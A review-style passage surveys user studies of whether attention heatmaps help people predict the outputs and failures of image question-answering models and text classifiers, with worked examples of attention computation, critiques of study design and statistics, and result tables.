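# User studies of whether attention heatmaps help people understand model predictions

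## What is an attention heatmap, and how can one test whether it helps?

An attention heatmap colours the words of a text, or the regions of an image, according to how much weight a neural network gave them while computing an answer. Developers often show it to users as an explanation, in which the most deeply coloured word is supposed to be the one that mattered most to the model. Researchers run user studies to test whether the heatmap helps people, which is a separate question from whether it correctly shows what mattered to the model. Participants try to predict the model's answers, catch its errors or decide when to follow it, some with the heatmap and some without. The results depend heavily on which numbers the heatmap displays and on what the study measured.

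### From scores to colours

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. Attention is the step in which one position's vector takes in information from the others. Today's language models mostly build on the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced along with a network design called the transformer. The network computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. To score position A against position B, it multiplies A's query with B's key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and A's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, with d for the length of a key vector:

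Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Suppose a model classifies the review "the film was dull", and the position it uses for its prediction has scores of 0, 1, 0 and 2 with the four words.

| Word | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
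| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| was | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| dull | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |

The third column adds up to 12.11, and 7.39 divided by 12.11 is 0.61. The weights sum to one, apart from rounding. A program then maps the weights to shades, so "dull" is dark, "film" is pale and the other two words are nearly white.

The weights are purely relative. Adding ten to every score in the table would leave them unchanged, so a dark "dull" means only that "dull" scored higher than its neighbours. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the model therefore cannot lower all the weights at once, even when no token is very relevant. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 200 studies of where the excess weight goes. It typically goes to tokens that carry little information, such as the first token of a text, a separator mark or a patch of background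 in an image. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads (a head is one of several attention computations that run side by side). *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, an older text generator. An unedited heatmap from such a model would mostly colour the first token. A designer can delete that token and rescale the rest, but viewers will not know that this was done.

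Attention weights are also never negative, so the colour on "dull" cannot show whether the word pushed the prediction towards "negative" or away from it. To address this, *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) tries removing the softmax step so that values can be negative.

### One picture out of hundreds

The example above has one set of weights, but a real transformer has many because each of its layers contains several attention heads. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers of eight heads. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counts 384 separate attention patterns (24 layers × 16 heads) for every input to BERT-Large, a language model from 2018. His visualisation tool lets a specialist browse all of them as thumbnails, and *AttentionViz* (2023) does something similar for models with 144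 heads. A study participant usually sees only one picture, so someone has to choose which one to show.

Mylonas and colleagues counted the possible heatmaps for a model that classifies text. One can average the heads, multiply them together, or pick a single one, and do the same with the layers. The result is a square table of weights from every token to every other, which one can reduce to one number per word in four common ways. With H heads per layer and M layers, this makes (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible heatmaps for the same model and sentence. The formula gives 784 for a model with 12 heads and 12 layers, and 1,872 for BERT-Large.

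Averaging the heads is the common choice, but it can hide what each head does. Suppose one head gives the words in "the film was dull" the weights 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45, linking "film" with "dull", while a second head gives them 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. The average is 0.25 for every word, so the heatmap is uniformly pale. A viewer would conclude that the model gave no word more weight than another, although each head strongly favoured two words. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer several heads because averaging within a single head stops the model from attending to different kinds of information at once. *GMAR* (2025) makes the same criticism of image-model displays that treat all heads alike.

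Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show how much heads can differ. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. One head had high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances that the answer mentioned. Two other heads had high weights on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn a coefficient for each head by removing random pieces of the input and checking which heads' weights predict the effect on the output. The result is much more reliable than a plain average across heads, but it no longer displays raw attention weights.

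The choice of layer affects what a heatmap means. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "dull" already contains information from "film" and the other words, so a later layer's weight on that position is not only a weight on "dull". *Attention rollout*, a method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace weights back to the input by multiplying them through the layers. The paper also cautions that the network mixes the heads' outputs after every layer, so a heatmap of a single head is incomplete. *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) addresses the problem by showing a second map beside the attention map, with estimates of how much each token contributed to the head's output.

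The heatmaps shown in user studies also depend on how they are computed. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, studied a model that answers questions about images and had four layers with 12 attention heads each. For their standard attention map, they averaged the weights on the image over all heads of the last layer and over all 115 input tokens. They chose this method by looking at examples, as is usual in the field. If such a map fails to help people, the failure is first of all evidence against this method.

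### Heatmaps from other sources

A saliency map is any display that marks parts of the input by estimated importance, and many saliency maps do not use attention weights. Grad-CAM highlights the image regions that count towards a particular answer. It finds them using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the network's internal image features changed slightly. LIME removes random parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model whose coefficients serve as importance scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a fixed amount of "relevance" back from the output, layer by layer, until it is divided among the parts of the input.

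Heatmaps made from LIME scores or gradients can look identical to attention heatmaps on screen, and some studies call them "attention" too. But they carry different information, so a user study of one kind of map is at best indirect evidence about another. LIME's scores come from removing words and can be negative, whereas attention weights are a by-product of running the model once. Gradients have weaknesses too. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports that many methods for images produce practically the same map whichever object one asks about, even when several are in view. Some methods combine attention and gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

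### The dispute over faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to a person. A heatmap that highlights the word "dull" in a negative review is plausible regardless of how the model reached its prediction. For some years, researchers tended to assume that attention heatmaps were also faithful.

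In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights are faithful in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with one layer of attention on top. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, but they found only weak agreement. On film reviews, the rank correlation (0 for none, 1 for identical order) of attention weights was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. On a set of newsgroup posts, no correlation was above 0.14. With a much simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65, which suggests that the mixing of words inside the recurrent network caused the weak agreement.

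Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should produce different predictions. They froze the rest of the network and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. Very often they found some. In one negative review, the original heatmap emphasised "waste" and the substitute emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few telling words determine the prediction and changing the weights did change it. They also acknowledged that gradients are not a gold standard and that the trained model might never have produced the substitute weights.

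Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) based their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on that last concession. They accepted the correlations but objected to the swapped weights, because a trained component computes the weights and one cannot detach them and choose new ones for each review. On some of the datasets, attention hardly mattered. A news classifier with all its attention weights fixed at the same value scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, against 0.964 with learned weights, so shuffling the weights there proves nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained entire models to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. The models managed this, though their weights could not differ from the original's as much as in the earlier search. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film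 reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with the imitator's. Learned weights evidently hold information about which words matter, but other weights could have led to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

Both papers dealt with classifiers of a kind now out of date. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the question in small text-generating transformers. They added a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16–24%. Two of the four models behaved as before, one showed effects that cancelled out, and the largest showed preliminary signs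 of getting worse. This favours the sceptics, but Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions apart, while the tests that found no effect on behaviour used distances of 40 to 90.

None of these experiments showed anyone a heatmap. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that judging plausibility takes human evaluation, and left it to future work. Establishing whether heatmaps are faithful would not settle whether they help. If the model nearly always calls a review negative when a negative word is dark, a reader can use that pattern to predict the verdict, even if the attention weights didn't cause it. A faithful heatmap could also be useless or even misleading. Suppose a model reads "not dull", gives both words heavy weight and wrongly calls the review negative. The heatmap correctly shows which words the model used, but a reader who sees "not" highlighted will probably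 assume that the model understood the negation, and will guess "positive".

### What could count as help

User studies measure several different things under the name of helpfulness, and a heatmap might improve one without touching the others.

In output prediction, a participant guesses what the model will answer. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, showed people an image and a question and had them pick the model's exact answer from the 1,000 it could give. Participants should give the model's answer even when it is wrong, which people find surprisingly hard. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, built a model that ignored the meaning of a question and returned the first place in a passage where the question's last word occurred. Participants with no heatmap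 matched its answer 16% of the time and gave the correct answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. When a model is usually right, people can predict it very well by answering the questions themselves, so the test won't reveal that they are doing this. A sound test therefore needs many cases where the model's answer differs from the correct one.

Output prediction can also mislead when a model answers by selecting a phrase from a passage. The heatmap may highlight that very phrase, and a participant can copy it without understanding anything about the model. Some experimenters therefore show heatmaps only in training. González and colleagues think this makes the task so hard to learn that people fall back on their own beliefs, and they limited the highlighting to ten tokens instead.

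In failure prediction, participants predict only whether the model will be right or wrong. This task is closer to what a user needs, and it requires different information. A map may show which object the model is about to name without any sign that the name is wrong.

Both tests are stand-ins for actual use, where a person normally sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left open whether people who predict a model better also work better with it. One can measure that directly as the accuracy of the final decisions, but this figure can mislead unless one also measures appropriate reliance, meaning that the person follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. If a person without a heatmap follows 70 of the 80 right answers and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones,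 80 decisions are correct. If the person trusts the model more with a heatmap, follows all 80 right answers and overrules only 2 of the wrong ones, 82 are correct. Accuracy rises by two points, but the person misses 18 of the model's errors instead of 10. In medicine or law, the harm from those extra missed errors could far outweigh the gain.

Speed is easier to record, but a faster decision counts as help only if accuracy doesn't fall. In the experiment by González and colleagues, which used gradient heatmaps, not attention weights, one type of heatmap cut the average time per question for the word-matching model from 33.9 to 16.8 seconds. For a competent model, another type raised it from 34.6 to 47.4 seconds.

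Studies can also ask participants to rate how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation seemed. Ratings are easy to collect and, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues noted, had been the usual way to evaluate explanations. They mostly measure plausibility. Participants can rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't improve their results on any of the other measures, so ratings can't replace those measures.

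### Controls, baselines and small samples

People get better at predicting a model's output simply by seeing its answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave each participant 50 practice images and then 50 test images. Among participants who saw no explanations, those who were shown the model's actual answer after each practice image scored 51.11% on output prediction in the test phase, while those who got no feedback scored 21.27%. An experimenter who had shown everyone heatmaps and compared scores before and after would have credited the heatmaps with the whole gain. A study therefore needs a no-explanation control group that does the same task, with the same practice and feedback, but without the heatmap.

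A constant-guess baseline also guards against mistaking a high score for understanding. The model in that study was right on 58.29% of the cases used for failure prediction, so a participant who always answered "correct" would have scored 58.29%. Untrained participants scored 62.66%, which is almost 13 points above a coin toss but only about 4 points above this baseline. Had the model been right 90% of the time, a participant could have scored 90% while knowing nothing about when it fails. For output prediction, giving the model's most frequent answer to each question would have scored 31.43%. Untrained participants scored 21.27%, well below that baseline but far above blind guessing among 1,000 answers.

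If the heatmap group and the control group score about the same, heatmaps may still help, because a study with few participants can easily miss a real effect. Suppose each group has 40 people, individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and heatmaps truly add 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 10 × √(2/40), or about 2.2 points, so the study has only about a 27% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 175 people per group. Overlapping error bars don't show that the groups are equal either, since two 95% intervals can overlap while the difference between the means is significant.

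Samples of that size are hard to get because nobody can serve in two conditions of such an experiment. What they learned about the model in the first would carry over into the second. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 people and had to spread them over every combination of task, feedback and explanation, with only seven different questions in the whole study. It is sensible to judge a null result by the confidence interval around the difference. An interval from −1 to +1 point is decent evidence that a heatmap makes no practical difference to the people and tasks in the study, whereas one from −4 to +8 points is still compatible with a worthwhile benefit.

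## Do attention maps help people predict the answers and failures of a model that answers questions about images?

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a written question about it, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and returns a short answer. These models suit tests of heatmaps because many compute attention weights over image regions and participants need no special knowledge to judge the answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that attention heatmaps did not measurably help people predict when a model would fail, and Ray and colleagues found that such heatmaps often mislead users. Four other studies found benefits, but most of those benefits are hard to attribute to the heatmap itself.

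The task is somewhat artificial, since a person who can see the picture rarely needs the model's answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had in mind users who do need it, such as blind people, or someone who can see a bird but doesn't know its species. Those users would need to know when to trust the model, and the experiments test whether people can learn this at all.

### What people learned from feedback

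Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a 2016 model that answered 62.2% of questions correctly on a standard test, compared with 83.3% for people. Each participant saw a single question paired with 100 different images, because patterns in the model's answers are easier to notice when the question stays the same. For failure prediction, the experimenters hid the model's answer, since participants could otherwise have checked it against the picture. For output prediction, they drew the images at random, so the question often made no sense for the image. For instance, a question about an umbrella might be paired with a picture that had none. The model could not reject such questions, so it answered them anyway.

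After each practice image, some participants learned whether the model had been right (failure prediction) or what it had answered (output prediction). Others practised without this feedback, and nobody received any during the test. The constant guess in the table is "correct" for failure prediction and the model's most frequent answer to the question for output prediction.

| | Failure prediction | Output prediction |
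|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.29% | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback added 13.09 points to failure prediction and 29.84 points to output prediction. People partly learned the model's vocabulary and the answers it tended to give. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with a part of the day, such as "daytime", rather than a clock time. But participants with feedback also beat the constant guess by almost 20 points on output prediction, so they must have learned which kinds of picture led to which answers. For example, they noticed that the model was bad at counting people and based its number on the rough layout of the scene.

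How people practise also matters. An earlier version of the work, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), tried to speed up learning by showing participants groups of 4 to 16 images that had all produced the same answer. Participants found this easy and guessed 68.7% of the answers correctly in practice, compared with 49.3% for people who practised on single images. On the test, which used single images for everyone, they scored only 41.6%, about ten points below the people who had practised on single images. They had learned to see what a group of images had in common, which helped less when they had to judge one image.

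The 2017 version also reports a separate study of what people expect from such a model before they know anything about it. The 88 participants judged 1,000 pairs of questions and images and predicted that the model would answer 75.46% of them correctly, but it answered only 61.52% correctly. Their predictions were right 59.88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed "correct". Untrained people are evidently too optimistic, especially about questions that involve counting, so a heatmap that only makes the model look sensible would make them even more overoptimistic.

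### What the heatmaps added

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three displays. The first was a pair of attention heatmaps, which coloured image regions and question words by their attention weights. The second was a Grad-CAM map, which uses gradients, for the model's top answer. The third was a bar chart that showed the model's confidence in its five best answers without naming them.

They also varied when people saw a display. In one arrangement, participants had the display throughout and received feedback in practice. In another, participants got no feedback and saw the display only in the test. In a third, participants had feedback and the display in practice, but not in the test. This last arrangement tests whether people learn something about the model from a heatmap that they can still use without it. No display produced a statistically significant difference from the matching control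 group in any arrangement, on either task.

In the 2017 version, people who had both feedback and a display were slightly worse at predicting the model's output than people who had feedback alone. The difference was not significant, but a possible reason for it is that it was easy to see patterns in the displays that did not exist, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues had noticed when they tried the tasks themselves.

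The failure of the confidence bars is unsurprising, because the model's confidence contained little information about whether its answers were right. When the experimenters used a simple cut-off on confidence to predict the model's failures, they were right 60% of the time, less than two points better than always guessing "correct".

Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict failures from the question and the Grad-CAM map, and it reached 73.14%. A similar network that received ordinary image features instead of the map reached 65%. So the Grad-CAM maps did contain information about failure, but participants couldn't use it. The comparison is a little unfair to participants, who practised on 50 examples, while the networks trained on two thirds of a large data set. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not run this check on the attention heatmaps, so we don't know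 whether those contained information that participants overlooked.

### How large a benefit the experiment could have missed

The study had 280 participants in total, but few in each condition. In the 2017 version, two people did each task for each of the seven questions, so each condition had 14 people. The final version has the same averages for the groups with and without feedback, so those groups were presumably no larger.

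Each score comes from 50 test images. Even if every participant had a true accuracy of 75%, scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), or about 6 points. The difference between the average scores of two groups of 14 would then have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The experiment would therefore need a true benefit of roughly 7 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

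Real participants differ in skill and the seven questions differ in difficulty, so a standard deviation of 10 points seems more realistic. That raises the required benefit to about 11 points, though comparing people who had the same question could lower it a little. The experiment was large enough to detect the 13-point effect of feedback, but it would have missed a 3-point benefit from heatmaps about seven times out of eight.

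The experimenters tried several arrangements and two tasks, so they would probably have noticed if attention heatmaps had helped as much as 50 examples with feedback. They can't rule out a benefit of a few points. The result is still useful to a developer choosing between heatmaps and feedback, because feedback is easy to provide and has a large effect.

### Why a relevant heatmap doesn't signal a right answer

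Ray and colleagues studied a newer, transformer-based model and found that attention heatmaps often misled people. A heatmap would highlight a relevant region of the image even though the model's answer was wrong. This may explain the earlier experiment's null result.

Ray and colleagues measured each heatmap's relevance, meaning how closely it matched the regions that people look at to answer the same question. The human data came from VQA-HAT, a dataset made by giving people blurred images and recording which parts they unblurred. Researchers often compare two such maps by computing the rank correlation between the weights they give to each region.

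For their analysis, Ray and colleagues assumed that people expect a right answer when the heatmap highlights a relevant region and a wrong answer when it highlights something else. A heatmap helps a person who follows this rule only if the highlighted regions are clearly more relevant when the model is right than when it is wrong. But the baseline model's heatmap often highlighted relevant regions when the answer was wrong and irrelevant ones when it was right, according to *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, a demonstration page for the method.

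A heatmap is a poor guide to whether an answer is right if it looks relevant about equally often for right and wrong answers. Suppose, for illustration, that it looks relevant for 60 of 100 right answers and 59 of 100 wrong ones. A person who predicts a right answer only when the heatmap looks relevant will be correct about 60 of the right answers and 41 of the wrong ones, or 101 out of 200, which is barely better than guessing. The real participants did somewhat better, presumably because they could also tell from the question and the picture whether a case was hard.

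Even a faithful heatmap can highlight the right region when the model answers wrongly, because many mistakes happen in how the model uses the information it finds there. A model asked to count the people in a picture may put nearly all its attention weight on the crowd and still get the number wrong. In an example from *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, the attention is on the orange juice, but the model still answers "no". One participant in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues commented that even when the model was looking at the right spot, it didn't always guess correctly.

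How relevance relates to right and wrong answers depends on the model and on how one combines its attention weights. Another model might attend to irrelevant parts of the image whenever it is about to fail, and its heatmaps would then be informative under the same rule. The analysis is helpful because a developer can run it before recruiting participants. If relevance is the same for right and wrong answers, there is little reason to expect users to do better with the heatmap.

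### Error maps

Ray and colleagues proposed showing people a second picture, called an error map, that highlights regions where the model is likely to make a mistake. They trained a separate network to predict whether the VQA model would answer correctly, then used Grad-CAM to find the regions that contributed to that network's prediction. An error map is therefore a gradient-based saliency map of the separate network and does not show the VQA model's attention weights.

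Attention heatmaps and error maps can complement each other. If both highlight the crowd, a user can infer that the model used the right part of the image but will probably misread it. XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, the method's documentation in an online toolkit, reports that people's accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right rose from 57% to 60% when error maps were added.

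The paper's abstract puts the improvement in users' understanding of model correctness at "an expected 30%" over the baselines. That figure can't describe overall accuracy, which rose by only 3 points, a relative increase of about 5%. A gain of 30 percentage points would have brought accuracy to 87%, and a relative gain of 30% would have brought it to about 74%.

The 30% figure may describe improvement relative to chance. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, so participants without error maps were about 7 points better than chance and those with error maps about 10 points better. That is an improvement of around 40%, though it could be nearer to 30% because both accuracies are rounded. The word "expected" also suggests a calculated figure more than an observed difference between two groups. Under either reading, the 3-point difference is more useful for judging how often users will be correct.

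It is also unclear whether people needed a map to get this benefit. The failure predictor produces a probability that the answer is wrong, and an interface could display that number directly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggested this in 2017, after one of their networks predicted failures with 81% accuracy from the VQA model's full list of output probabilities. Adding a control group that sees only the number would test whether the location of the highlighted region adds anything. If it doesn't, the benefit would come from the warning, which the heatmap gives only indirectly.

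Ray and colleagues also turned their analysis into an automatic score for heatmaps. A map scores well if it resembles human attention when the model is right and marks error-prone regions when the model is wrong. The score had a correlation above 0.97 with how well people predicted whether the model was right, though a correlation this high is easier to reach when only a few types of explanation are compared. According to XAITK, the score can't replace tests with users, but it may save developers from testing maps that have no chance of helping.

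### A benefit from text and heatmap together

The largest gains in failure prediction come from *Multimodal Explanations* by Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), who built a system that answers a question about an image and then produces a heatmap and a sentence justifying the answer. They also built a version that names the activity in a photograph, such as mowing a lawn or mountain biking. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and judged whether the system had been right. It was right in exactly half of the cases, so always giving the same judgment would have scored 50%.

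| What produced the explanation | Questions about images | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| System trained on plain descriptions of images | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| System that writes text without using attention | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full system, with text and heatmap | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full system raised accuracy by 12.5 points on questions and by 29 points on activities. Text alone gave most of the benefit on activities, but text has an advantage in this test that has little to do with explanation. Participants could often work out the hidden answer from the sentence and compare it with the correct one. The system writes its sentence to fit its answer, even when that answer is wrong. In one case, it mistook an activity for vacuuming, highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a justification for "vacuuming". A participant who knows the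 correct activity can see that the sentence doesn't fit. The people who wrote the training sentences avoided naming the activity, but a sentence about "pushing a lawn mower over a grassy lawn" leaves little doubt about it.

A heatmap can reveal the answer in the same way, for example by highlighting the vacuum-like object. The experiment doesn't show how much this helped, because no group saw the heatmap on its own. The full system did better than the one without attention, by 8.5 points on questions and 4 points on activities, but the attention step also improved the sentences. On the activity images, judges rated 38.2% of the full system's sentences at least as good as a human explanation, against 21.4% for the system without attention. The differences are also not very certain. All the percentages in the table fall on half points, as they would with 200 judgements per condition. If so,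 the 8.5-point difference has a standard error of nearly 5 points and could be due to chance.

The heatmap is also unusual because it shows the attention weights of the component that writes the justification. This component receives the answer as an input, so its attention weights could not have influenced the answer. Park and colleagues compared both the writing component's weights and the answering component's weights with regions that people had marked as evidence, and the writing component's weights matched them better. For activities, the rank correlation was 0.39 for the writing component and only 0.01 for the answering component. People who saw the full system's heatmap therefore got a more sensible picture than the one that shows how the system reached its answer.

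### A benefit when the model is wrong

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) divided 90 people into six groups of 15. One was a control group that saw no explanations, and another saw only attention heatmaps. A third group saw attention on whole objects. A fourth saw labelled boxes, a diagram of how the objects relate and a written explanation, and a fifth saw all of these explanations. The sixth saw the heatmap and could then draw a new one, which the system used to compute another answer.

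Participants predicted whether the model would be right, then saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities. The control group also received this feedback, so the comparison measures what explanations add to the feedback. Sessions lasted at most an hour and drew on nearly 4,000 image-question pairs, with no yes-or-no or counting questions. These were much more varied than the seven questions in the earlier experiment, so participants had less opportunity to learn how the model handles any one question.

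Participants' average accuracy was higher in every explanation group than in the control group. The difference was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). The participants probably learned to recognise some failures, rather than just becoming more pessimistic about the model. Guessing "wrong" more often, regardless of the case, would raise overall accuracy only if the model was wrong more than half the time. That seems unlikely, since a model of the same design in a later study by the same research group was right on 64–81% of questions about actions, attributes and objects.

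This result may not apply to heatmaps alone, because Alipour and colleagues report one test across the groups, not a separate one for people who saw only the heatmap, and several of the other explanations contained information that people had written about the images. The p-values are also too small. The chi-squared test they come from treats every trial as independent, but 15 people in the control group produced 4,124 trials, or about 275 each. If differences between people account for just 2% of the variation in outcomes, 275 trials from one person provide only about as much information as 42 independent ones. The effect might still be significant in a test that accounts for this, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

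The group that saw all the explanations was no more accurate than the others, and in interviews some participants said they felt overwhelmed or were confused when explanations conflicted. People who could redraw the heatmap were more confident in their predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average.

The participants' ratings fit the pattern that Ray and colleagues later described. Before each prediction, people rated how helpful they found the explanation. Those who gave high ratings predicted better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. People seem to find an explanation helpful when it makes them expect a right answer, so it misleads them when the model is wrong.

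*Can You Explain That?* (2019) describes a cooperative game in which explanations also appeared to help most when the model did badly. A person tries to identify a secret image by asking questions of a VQA model that can see it. In rounds where most of the model's answers were wrong, players did significantly better if they had at least a few correct explanations. An explanation can make up for a bad answer, for instance by revealing something about the image that the answer got wrong. However, identifying the image is not the same as predicting the model, and rounds with good explanations may have been easier in other ways.

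### Learning what kinds of question a model is good at

The best evidence in favour of plain attention heatmaps comes from *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020). It tested whether people can learn which types of question a model handles well, rather than asking them about individual answers. Participants worked through 25 blocks of four questions, one each about an action, an attribute such as colour, an object and a count. After each block, they ranked the four types by how well the model had done. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities, and half also saw an attention heatmap before the answers.

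The experiment covered two models, with ten people per group. One was an older model with a single attention step over the image. The other was a transformer with four layers of 12 heads each, apparently the same design that Ray and colleagues later used for failure prediction. The transformer's heatmap was an average over the 12 heads. The table gives the correlation between participants' rankings in the last blocks and the model's true order, where 1 is a perfect match.

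| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| Transformer | 0.611 | 0.921 | 0.00000004 |

The benefit is large with the transformer but small and not significant with the older model. The transformer's correlation of 0.921 is about as high as anyone could expect. The transformer was right on 88.35% of action questions and 86.63% of attribute questions. Over 25 questions of each type, that gap amounts to less than half a question, so nobody could reliably learn the order of those two types from experience. On the usual formula, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so a person who ranked the others correctly and guessed the order of these two would average 0.9.

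The control group is the weak point. Both models had the same true order of question types, but people without heatmaps reached 0.757 for one and 0.611 for the other. The near-tie in the transformer's results may explain part of this gap, but the gap is three times as large as the change the heatmap made for the older model. Each group had ten people, so a few inattentive participants could have lowered the average considerably. The very small p-value doesn't remove this worry, because it was probably calculated by treating repeated rankings by the same people as separate observations.

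The benefit, if real, doesn't contradict the null result for failure prediction. Someone predicting a single failure has to judge one answer from one heatmap, and Ray and colleagues found that heatmaps often look relevant even when the answer is wrong. Someone ranking types of question can combine impressions from 100 heatmaps and check them against the answers. Heatmaps for counting questions might look scattered more often than heatmaps for action questions, even if no single heatmap is a reliable sign of a wrong answer. Alipour and colleagues found that participants rated more heatmaps as unhelpful for counting questions, where both models were weakest, than for action questions, where both were strongest (17% versus 8% for the older model, and 7% versus 3% for the transformer).

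## Do highlighted words help people predict what a text classifier will say?

A text classifier reads a passage and gives it a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In output-prediction tests, people try to guess that label. People who see the words with the highest attention weights in a film review can usually name its label. But when people see highlights only on practice texts, they don't measurably improve at predicting labels for other texts.

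### Separating the model's label from the true one

People can predict an accurate classifier's answers well just by judging the texts themselves. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used a film-review classifier that was right 93.5% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about the classifier but judges 95% of reviews correctly would agree with it on about 89% of them (0.935 × 0.95 + 0.065 × 0.05), if the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. In a random sample of 20 reviews, the classifier would make only about one mistake, which is too few to show much about whether people can predict its mistakes.

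Studies usually pick the test texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. A reader who just gives the true labels would then score 50%. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each label. Some recent studies still don't balance their texts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test on texts where the models were 80–90% accurate, so participants could have scored 80–90% by giving the true labels.

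Balancing doesn't fully solve the problem, because readers and classifiers may misjudge the same texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human participants. Given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, these models matched the tested classifier on more than 70% of texts in several datasets, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. Even if the models matched all its correct labels, they must also have repeated at least 40% of its mistakes. A human score of 70% on a balanced test may therefore reflect shared mistakes more than understanding of the classifier, and researchers need a control group to tell the two apart.

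### Recovering a label from a few words

The best human results for attention come from *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020). A program picked a few words from a text, and a person who saw only those words tried to guess the label. The classifier was a recurrent network with attention, like those in the dispute over faithfulness.

Two people labelled 200 film reviews, and two others labelled 200 pairs of sentences. For each review, people saw the chosen words as a shuffled word cloud. For each sentence pair, the classifier predicted whether the second sentence followed from the first, and people saw a shuffled cloud of chosen words from the first sentence and the full second sentence. The table shows how often people's labels matched the classifier's, with the average number of words they saw in brackets. Ranges cover two versions of a method.

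| How the program chose the words | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 89.25% (5) | 72.00% (4) |
| Erasure | 89.25% (5) | 72.50% (4) |
| Gradients | 73.50% (5) | 65.75% (4) |
| Sparse attention, highest weights | 89.00–89.25% (5) | 68.25–70.00% (4) |
| Sparse attention, all words with any weight | 86.50–87.75% (13–27) | 72.25–75.25% (8–13) |
| Hard attention | 79.00–83.75% (24–39) | 74.50–79.25% (6–15) |
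| Program trained to communicate the label | 96.75% (3) | 58.00% (3) |

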